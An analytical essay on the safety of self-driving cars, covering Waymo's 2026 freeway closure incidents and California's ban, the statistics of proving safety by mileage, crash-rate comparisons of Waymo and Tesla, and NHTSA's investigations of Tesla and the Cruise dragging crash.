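Waymo knew what might be difficult about freeways before it offered freeway rides to the public. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" at a press event before the launch. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director, pointed out that collisions are more severe at freeway speed. He also said that construction and police activity can differ on freeways, and both caused trouble within a year.

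| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how cars learn of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo halts freeway rides, then updates the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed lanes | Waymo narrows its operating limits on 6 November |
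| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed off with cones | Waymo adds restrictions on 10 and 11 November |
| 11 November | | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo halts freeway rides nationwide |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring incidents. In Phoenix the cars missed the signs. In the Bay Area they drove between cones, either because the software didn't recognise the construction zone or because it prioritised avoiding some other hazard. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS San Francisco that his car sped up among construction signs with police behind it. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

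Waymo's remedy in June made the software better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information on planned closures and enabled remote staff to help more. Freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received the update. Public rides came back later, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported their return on 29 July.

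The autumn's closed-lane incidents had begun by 1 October. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that late that month Waymo expanded by that amount within a week, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. Much of the new area had no freeway service, so the expansion didn't necessarily add to the problem. But Waymo didn't slow the expansion of its other capabilities while the fault in one remained unresolved.

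On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but naturally slowed down and stayed behind the first time he met one. The Waymo car tried to pass. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A video of the encounter spread widely.

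Waymo narrowed its operating limits that day to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, another three cars drove through lanes that workers had marked off with cones (Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026)). This is probably the most telling event in the sequence, because the limit depended on the ability that was failing. A Level 4 system is supposed to stay within its limits without human help, but if Waymo's information didn't include a closure, the car itself had to recognise that the lane was off limits.

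California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to exclude freeways. It called driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited the repeated entries into zones where people were working. It noted that earlier restrictions and corrections hadn't prevented the November incidents. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides the same day in all five markets that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the public learned of both decisions on 17 November.

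Two days later Waymo filed the recalls on closed lanes (26E086) and hand signals (26E087), each covering 4,488 vehicles. It had already finished the software fix for hand signals, but for closed lanes it had only a temporary remedy, which was to keep the cars off freeways. On 30 November Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes, and the freeway ban remained in place.

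### How well the stages worked

Waymo and California suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide on a single day and left the rest of the service running. Being able to do this is an advantage of expanding in separate steps. Tesla had no comparable boundary around difficult roads when regulators questioned Autopilot, because its customers chose where to use it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of the autumn. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the ban as firmer than regulators' earlier actions. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco called it an opportunity to improve the technology, and said the cars remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context (WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026)).

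The harmless outcomes are weak evidence that the incidents were safe. If each entry into a closed lane had a one-in-five chance of causing a collision, 11 entries would still pass without one about 9% of the time (0.8 to the power of 11). The evidence is even weaker than that because several cars entered the same closure and so faced similar conditions. Cars that share software also repeat one another's mistakes. On 18 May, seven Waymos drove into a closure whose confusing cones might have misled only one careless human driver.

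According to Potter, Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", and they were rare compared with half a million rides a week. But their causes were closely related, and they continued after the mitigations in April, the recall in June and the new limits on 6 November. Before the freeway launch, state senator Dave Cortese had warned that Waymo was taking a tremendous risk in its ambition to grow quickly. The kind of tragedy he feared has not happened, but a company that bases each expansion on the results of the last should demand stronger evidence every time the same fault returns. Waymo resumed carrying passengers on freeways within about ten weeks of the May incidents.

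A more basic problem is that the early stages couldn't have shown whether the cars could handle freeway closures. Waymo could learn little about closures from years of driving on the streets of Chandler. Even on the trial freeway rides, the cars probably encountered few closures and even fewer police traffic breaks. Waymo treated freeways as one step in its expansion, but freeway conditions vary widely in difficulty. Smaller steps might have helped, such as starting only on stretches with no scheduled roadworks, but they would also have made the service less useful. Koopman noted that freeway access matters a great deal for trips to airports.

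To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In the meantime it is testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, which returns that part of the programme to an early stage. This will produce weaker evidence by Waymo's own account, since the company argues in its "10 lessons" post that driving with nobody in the car reveals situations that human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over. If a specialist sees the cones and brakes, for example, Waymo may not learn whether the software would have stopped.

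## What driving in public taught, and what mileage can prove

By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and that autumn they were still driving into closed freeway lanes. A developer can use road miles to find faults, to fix them, or to show that the system as a whole is safe, and doing well at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Public driving is very good for finding faults but less reliable for fixing them. Proving safety takes far more miles than most people expect, and the software and roads have to stay much the same throughout.

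### Finding faults

Tesla's customers drive on many kinds of roads, so their cars encounter many unusual situations. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former data labelers, who annotated video from customers' cars for training the software. They described clips in which Full Self-Driving (FSD) hit a concrete wall, nearly struck construction workers and failed to give motorcyclists enough room. One team in Palo Alto, nicknamed the "trauma team", reviewed near misses with pedestrians. In some clips, the driver took over at the last second because the software had not recognised somebody in a crosswalk.

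Clips like these are useful because a supervised fleet can expose a dangerous fault without anyone getting hurt, as long as the driver is watching. Ordinary use also turns up faults that a test team would be unlikely to think of. In one video on social media, sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. But four former employees said Tesla often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts, so it seems to have learned from publicity as well as from its own data.

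Reuters did not see the videos, and labelers see only the clips Tesla assigns them. The labelers' accounts are evidence of what kinds of faults existed, but not of how common they were.

Waymo has a much smaller fleet, but its cars have no driver whose interventions could hide the software's mistakes. It uses an AI system called the Critic to search the fleet's driving for bad behaviour, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, and it also collects complaints from riders and communities. According to Waymo, the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation. However, Waymo limits where its cars operate, so their driving can't reveal faults on roads outside those limits.

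### Fixing faults

When Waymo finds a fault, it gathers recordings of similar situations, labels them automatically, retrains its models and tests the result in simulation. Tesla also retrains its software on recordings from the road. A software tester writing on CleanTechnica explained that this is harder than ordinary debugging because a neural network learns from examples and has no written specification, so testers can't check it against every condition in the design.

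Retraining can therefore fix one fault and cause another. Two of the former labelers told Reuters that each FSD update improved some behaviour and made other behaviour worse. Screens in their Utah office showed how many miles FSD drove between driver interventions, and one labeler said the figure went "up and down like the stock market". That is one person's recollection, and the figure also depends on how quickly drivers step in. But Waymo had a similar problem in 2025, when an update led its cars to pass stopped school buses, and violations continued after the fix.

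Tesla also needed more than its customers' data to run taxis. In the six months before the Austin launch, its Utah labeling staff doubled to about 300, according to three former employees, and most of the work was for Austin. Tesla filmed the service area, and labelers annotated its traffic lights, signs and other features. One labeler said the company had trained the car for a restricted zone and added, "You can't get creative outside of that." Musk had dismissed similar local preparation at Waymo as too costly and slow.

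Four of Reuters' sources thought Tesla could need years to expand its taxi service safely. Tesla has since opened the service in six more cities, but the speed of expansion doesn't show how safe the taxis are.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Their paper, *Driving to Safety*, starts with the most favourable case, in which the test cars never have a fatal crash.

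Suppose that a car has a probability *F* of causing a death in any one mile. Its chance of getting through that mile without a death is 1 − *F*, and its chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. If this chance is only 5%, then a fleet that does get through *n* miles has given 95% confidence that its true death rate is below *F*. For any confidence level *C*, the miles needed are therefore:

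(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *F*)

Because *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, which gives a simpler rule:

*n* ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *F*

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3.00, divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

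If one death occurs during the driving, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers, rather than just no worse, takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock also did the calculation for injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
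|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that cars are 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the second row is so high because a precise estimate requires about 96 fatal crashes, and safe cars rarely have them.

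Tesla's taxis show how little a clean record can prove. Tesla Mag reported no injuries in 3.1 million miles without an employee aboard, fewer than the 3.9 million miles in the table. The national injury rate is also too easy a benchmark for taxis that drive only in mapped areas and at low speeds.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and also need simulation, other tests and pilot studies. They thought that even with these methods, some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

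### Why an update makes old miles count for less

The rule assumes that *F* stays the same for every mile, but a software update, a new city or a move onto freeways may change it. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need about 69 weeks to reach 275 million miles, and no developer would leave known faults in its software for that long. So the faster a developer fixes faults, the less its earlier miles prove about the cars now on the road.

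Old miles still have some value. In a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher noted that Kalra and Paddock's approach assumes "invariance of everything", which makes it useful mainly for exposing claims that would be too optimistic even in the best conditions. He and his colleagues instead calculate how much road driving should add to the confidence a developer already has from designing and testing the car. This is more realistic, because developers know something about a car before they put it on the road. But much of that earlier confidence comes from the company's own tests, which outsiders usually can't check.

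### Waymo's crash record

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint submitted to a journal, is the best recent comparison of Waymo with human drivers. It covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Excluding freeways, Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles in that period, and people drove about 222 billion in the same urban areas.

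The main difficulty was that companies had to report tiny incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the incident descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged the answer to be yes or maybe for 159 of the 736 crashes on public roads across all companies. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of those 159.

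| | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four areas | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Injury crashes, all areas | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes. For all four areas together, the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% below the human rate, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The mix of cities doesn't explain the result either, because Waymo's rate is still 67% lower when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city.

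Other differences are harder to rule out. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo probably did more of its driving on slow streets, but there is no breakdown of mileage by speed limit to check this. Almost half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which left fewer people to injure and makes Waymo's injury figure look better.

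Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but this is very weak evidence about its death rate. Human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on these roads. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results show these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That is a fair reading, but the data end in December 2024, so the study provides no direct evidence about the freeway rides and metropolitan areas Waymo has added since, or about the 2025 update that caused the school-bus violations. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found similar advantages, which suggests that Waymo has stayed about as safe while expanding. They also caution that the results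 may not apply to future locations.

Waymo's own researchers published the main peer-reviewed comparisons in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Kusano and colleagues found in 2024 that Waymo's crash rate was 55% lower over 7.1 million miles, and in 2025 they compared different types of crash over 56.7 million. The researchers handled underreporting differently from IIHS, either by adding an estimate of unreported crashes or by counting only crashes that are less likely to go unreported, such as those that set off an airbag.

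The result is more convincing because these methods agree, but the studies are less independent than they look, because the 2025 paper and the IIHS study cover largely the same driving and both rely on mileage supplied by Waymo. Other companies release little or no driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, also complain that the federal crash reports lack the mileage needed for such comparisons.

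### Tesla's safety claim

Tesla claims a larger safety advantage than Waymo does, on much weaker evidence. Its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in July 2025 that a car on FSD was "10x safer". That November, Musk claimed 85% fewer crashes in a chart he showed shareholders, and Tesla has since described FSD on its website as seven times safer than the average driver. For an investigation published in May 2026, Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten of them considered the statistics misleading marketing.

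The clearest error is that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with a federal figure for other drivers that covered every crash in which a vehicle was towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation using only airbag crashes for both groups. Teslas using FSD or Autopilot then went about three times as far between crashes as the average car, instead of ten times.

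Tesla's figures also mix different kinds of road, so Benedetti did not conclude that FSD makes driving three times safer. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone has one serious crash per 4 million miles on motorways and one per million miles elsewhere. A group that does 80% of its driving on motorways will average 2.5 million miles between crashes, while a group that does 30% there will average about 1.3 million. The first group looks almost twice as safe, although both are equally safe on each kind of road. Tesla's data show that customers use FSD mostly on highways, and research shows that drivers often avoid driver assistance where it feels unsafe.

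Teslas are also newer, with an average age of 4.1 years compared with 12.8 for all American vehicles. Newer cars of most makes have features such as automatic emergency braking, so some of Tesla's advantage would probably remain with FSD turned off.

Tesla may also be undercounting its own crashes. It attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on within the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla's count therefore omits a crash that happens six seconds after a driver takes over from a bad manoeuvre. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised these problems with NHTSA in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Most of the letter relies on Reuters, so it isn't independent confirmation. But it adds that Tesla acknowledges that poor mobile reception or damage to a car's communications can affect the data it receives,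 and such damage is most likely in severe crashes.

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. In its published safety report, it says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year, but warns that drivers must supervise it. Some researchers called that estimate meaningless because it depends on replacing every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, with a Tesla that has FSD. Tesla corrected one fault in November 2025 by removing Autopilot from the figures. Autopilot had made the average look better because it is meant for highways, where crashes are rarer.

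None of this shows that FSD makes driving more dangerous. Benedetti's figure still favours Tesla, and Tesla has the data needed for the remaining corrections. The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to disclose mileage, road types and the methods behind their safety claims, which would let outsiders check those claims.

Even a perfect comparison would measure only how safe a driver and FSD are together. It could not show that the software is safe alone, because the data leave out the crashes that drivers prevent. Letting drivers text would remove the supervision that helped produce the statistics, yet Musk told the November meeting that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people do so while using FSD.

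### The cost of waiting

The strongest argument for releasing imperfect cars is that people die while everyone waits for better ones. Nidhi Kalra, who had co-written the mileage study, and David Groves modelled these deaths in 2017. Their RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

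For each future year, the model estimates road deaths with and without automated cars. The user supplies the assumptions, such as how fast people adopt the cars and how quickly safety improves. RAND's description of the model explains that it doesn't predict these.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040 and people adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

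In every condition Kalra and Groves tried, early release saved at least as many lives in the long run as waiting, and in some it saved over half a million more. Early release also saved more lives over the first 15 years in nearly all conditions, according to a passage from the report in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

This result follows partly from the starting condition, because if every automated car is already safer than the driver it replaces, each one sold tends to reduce deaths. The rest comes from the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more. Kalra and Groves considered it implausible that cars would improve quickly without wide deployment.

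Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" and pointed out that nobody agreed on how to compare automated cars with human drivers (Medical Xpress, 2017). His second point is more damaging. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that a car's death rate is 10% lower than that of human drivers would take about 51 billion miles, so a regulator could not confirm by test driving that a car had passed the threshold before letting it go on sale. If the car was actually 10% worse, early release would cause additional deaths until somebody noticed.

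Kalra acknowledged this gap. She also warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry, and thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" the two policies. (RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a company developing automated vehicles, and said he had no influence on the report.) In February 2017, months before the study appeared, she had proposed in testimony published by RAND that public exposure should increase gradually as cars met stricter safety criteria, an approach close to staged expansion.

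Waymo's record since then is evidence against the assumption that large safety gains need wide deployment. Its cars reached a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers after about 50 million driverless miles, roughly a sixty-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. That figure covers crashes, not deaths, on a limited set of roads, so it doesn't refute the model. But a small fleet prevents little harm. At the rates IIHS measured, Waymo's cars avoided about 60 injury crashes in four years, so the harm from waiting that Kalra and Groves described is real.

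RAND's model gives much less support to selling supervised systems. RAND argues that automated cars are never drunk, distracted or tired, but a Level 2 car still depends on a driver who may be any of these. The model also assumes that safety improves as the software does, but a driver who stops watching can cancel out part of the improvement. The model could still apply if somebody showed that drivers using a particular system were at least 10% safer than similar drivers in similar cars without it. Tesla's statistics don't include that comparison.

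A supervised fleet could also save lives indirectly if its data led to a safe driverless car sooner. Tesla's taxis will test this, but Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles without selling a public beta.

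## How regulators and courts responded

The argument for early release depends on both society and the developer acting on the faults that come to light. Federal regulators have investigated Tesla's software repeatedly since 2016, but they mostly act after a product is on sale and have often taken more than a year to reach a first conclusion. California, which requires driverless cars to get permission in advance, once took a company's cars off its roads in 22 days.

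### How a federal investigation works

Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, as American carmakers do with all their cars. On 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began, NHTSA opened a query into the data behind that certification. It wanted to know how far the certification depended on Tesla's decision that certain federal standards didn't apply to the car.

Investigations of possible defects usually start from owners' complaints, crash reports or news stories, but anyone can petition for one. In September 2026 a petitioner sent three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding through active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened a file 16 days later to decide whether to grant the petition.

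The first full stage of an NHTSA investigation is a preliminary evaluation of whether there may be a defect. If the evidence suggests a real and significant problem, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains. That analysis can end in a recall, or the agency can close the case. Tesla's customers kept using the software throughout the investigations described below.

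### The inquiry that found no defect

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 28 June and closed it on 19 January 2017.

According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the car's automatic emergency braking had not reacted, but no manufacturer the agency surveyed had designed such braking for vehicles crossing the car's path. The driver neither braked nor steered, although the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds. Since Autopilot required a fully attentive driver, NHTSA concluded that it had performed as designed. The agency identified no defect trend, but added that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

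If the driver's attention counts as part of the design, almost any failure to supervise becomes the driver's failure. NHTSA had grounds for a different conclusion. In its closing report, it listed restrictions on roads the system wasn't meant for among the things designers of Level 2 systems should consider, and it noted that Autopilot did not prevent use on any type of road. NHTSA did not investigate the name "Autopilot". Tesla had made one relevant change in September 2016, after which drivers who ignored repeated warnings lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

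The federal agency also reported that Teslas crashed almost 40% less often after Tesla installed Autosteer, a finding Tesla later cited. Outsiders couldn't check it for two years, until Quality Control Systems, a statistical consultancy, obtained the underlying data through a lawsuit. In 2019 the firm showed that most of the cars lacked the mileage records needed for the comparison, and that the crash rate had risen among those with complete records.

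### Two recalls and a query

In February 2023, 28 months after the first customers received the FSD beta, Tesla recalled the 362,758 cars that had it. NHTSA had found that the software could go straight on from a turn-only lane, roll through stop signs, enter junctions on a yellow light without enough caution and respond badly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but fixed the software with an over-the-air update.

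Musk called the word "recall" for an over-the-air software update "anachronistic and just flat wrong". The word does suggest that owners had to take their cars to a garage, which they didn't. But unlike an ordinary update, a recall obliges the company to describe the defect publicly and report on the repair, and it lets NHTSA return to the matter if the repair doesn't work.

The second recall came out of an investigation NHTSA opened in August 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. The NTSB had asked for a defect evaluation of Autopilot about 18 months earlier. By December 2023, when Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, NHTSA had abandoned its 2017 reasoning. It now held that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, so a design that let drivers stop watching the road could itself be defective.

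Tesla again disagreed but sent out an update. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from motorways and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla did not confine Autosteer to the roads it was meant for.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The agency soon identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The query was still open more than a year later.

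A crash in October 2026 shows how hard it is to judge such a remedy from outside. A Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Investigators had not confirmed from the car's data that FSD was running, and the police had not released the software version. Although the crash resembles those that started the 2021 investigation, it can't yet be used to judge the recall.

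| Subject of NHTSA's inquiry | Opened | Vehicles | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal Autopilot crash in Florida | 28 June 2016 | 43,781 | Closed on 19 January 2017 without a defect finding |
| Autopilot and drivers' attention | August 2021 | About 2.03 million recalled | Recall in December 2023; closed in April 2024 |
| Whether that recall worked | April 2024 | About 2.03 million | NHTSA asked Tesla for data in May 2024 |
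| FSD in low visibility | 17 October 2024 | 3,203,754 after the upgrade | Upgraded on 18 March 2026; NHTSA demanded further documents on 2 July |
| FSD and traffic violations | 7 October 2025 | 2,882,566 | NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 23 February 2026 |

### Sun glare and red lights

In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in poor visibility.

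NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that Tesla submitted its report of the crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after the death, and began developing an improvement to the detection software the next day. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation 16 weeks later and took another 17 months to upgrade it. Tesla started on a fix well before NHTSA started its investigation, which supports the claim that companies learn from public use. But by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified. As of March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had sent the update out or which cars had it.

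In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD warned drivers of impaired cameras only immediately before impact, if at all. The drivers may not have known that the system was no longer working properly. This failure is different from a driver not watching the road, because even an attentive driver relies partly on the car to show when its cameras are impaired.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help it calculate crash rates. It also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. iFeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying Electrek, reported a deadline of 12 August and possible fines of up to $27,874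 a day. From the title alone, outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla's engineers were opposing the removal of radar or describing a narrower problem.

NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 because cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction against a red light. Some of these crashes happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. People also complained that FSD had gone straight on from a turn-only lane, one of the faults covered by the February 2023 recall.

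In 2017 NHTSA assumed that requiring a supervisor was an adequate safeguard, but by 2025 it was testing that assumption for each kind of failure. It planned to examine whether FSD's unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision". For example, if a stationary car suddenly sets off against a red light, a driver who is watching may still not stop it in time.

Reuters reported that Tesla updated FSD the week the investigation opened. The formal process moved more slowly. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that NHTSA sent its questions on 3 December, by which time it was investigating 62 complaints. In January Tesla asked for five more weeks, and NHTSA agreed. According to NHTSA's log of extensions (2026), Tesla explained that it was answering three large requests at once and still had 8,313 records to review by hand.

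That workload was probably real, but Tesla can change the software many times before an investigation ends. NHTSA then has to establish whether there was a fault and which versions had it. The agency also had fewer people for this work. According to Land Line, it announced early in 2025 that it was laying off 4% of its staff, though it said this would not affect its investigations of Tesla.

### The crash-reporting order

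NHTSA learned of several of these crashes through an order it issued in June 2021. The order requires companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. At first, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them.

Four crash reports filed under the order prompted the low-visibility investigation. Before 2021, the agency relied much more on owners, police and journalists to learn of such crashes.

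NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025 to reduce the reporting burden. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a crash involving Level 2 driver assistance merely because a vehicle needed towing. Some of the lost reports were of little use, but Tesla's flawed safety comparison used towed vehicles as its benchmark, so the change makes it harder to do that comparison fairly with public data.

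The order depends on companies detecting and reporting their own crashes. In August 2025 NHTSA began auditing Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said the fault had been fixed, according to NHTSA (2025). In the low-visibility case, Tesla also described limits in how it stored and labelled crash data, which NHTSA thought could have led to under-reporting. These problems are a bad sign because Tesla justifies wide release by how much it learns from its fleet.

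Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold parts of their reports as confidential business information, including the software version and the description of what happened. Tesla has argued that publication would help competitors judge its technology. Waymo's fuller descriptions allowed IIHS to separate serious crashes from trivial ones.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases and noted similar redactions in the federal records. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the low-visibility investigation were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests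 for redaction.

NHTSA receives the unredacted information, so it can still order a recall. But the secrecy prevents other developers from learning from the crash, and customers can't tell whether their version of the software has the fault. If society accepts the risk of early release in return for lessons, it loses part of that return when the developer keeps the lessons private.

### The safety assessments that stayed voluntary

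After the Tempe crash, the NTSB proposed checks before road testing. In letters of 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing an automated driving system on public roads, and to evaluate whether each company had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of the operator. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit.

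These requirements would have addressed Uber's weaknesses quite precisely. A reviewer who asked how often managers watched the operators' video, or what replaced the second operator, would have found the gaps without waiting for a death. (A company can of course write a good plan and ignore it, which is why the NTSB asked for ongoing evaluation.)

NHTSA has not made the assessments compulsory. The NTSB says they are of "very limited benefit" because NHTSA doesn't evaluate them and many contain little meaningful safety information. The NTSB's summary of its recommendations lists none of the Tempe report's recommendations to NHTSA as closed. It lists as closed in December 2020 the recommendation that an association of state vehicle officials tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt such checks. Some states have since introduced rules on managing the risks of testing, but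 many haven't, so a developer can still choose where to test partly by how much a state requires.

### Cruise and California's permits

California grants permission in stages. The DMV issues one permit for testing with a driver, another for testing without one and a third for deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. The DMV can suspend a permit at once if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public.

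In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected, and the fire department had complained that the cars got in its way. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its fleet at the request of the California Department of Motor Vehicles.

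On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

SAE's definition of Level 4 calls for pulling over as the safe response to a crash, but doing so was dangerous here because the car hadn't detected the woman underneath it. A human driver would probably also have hit her, but would have been much more likely to get out and look.

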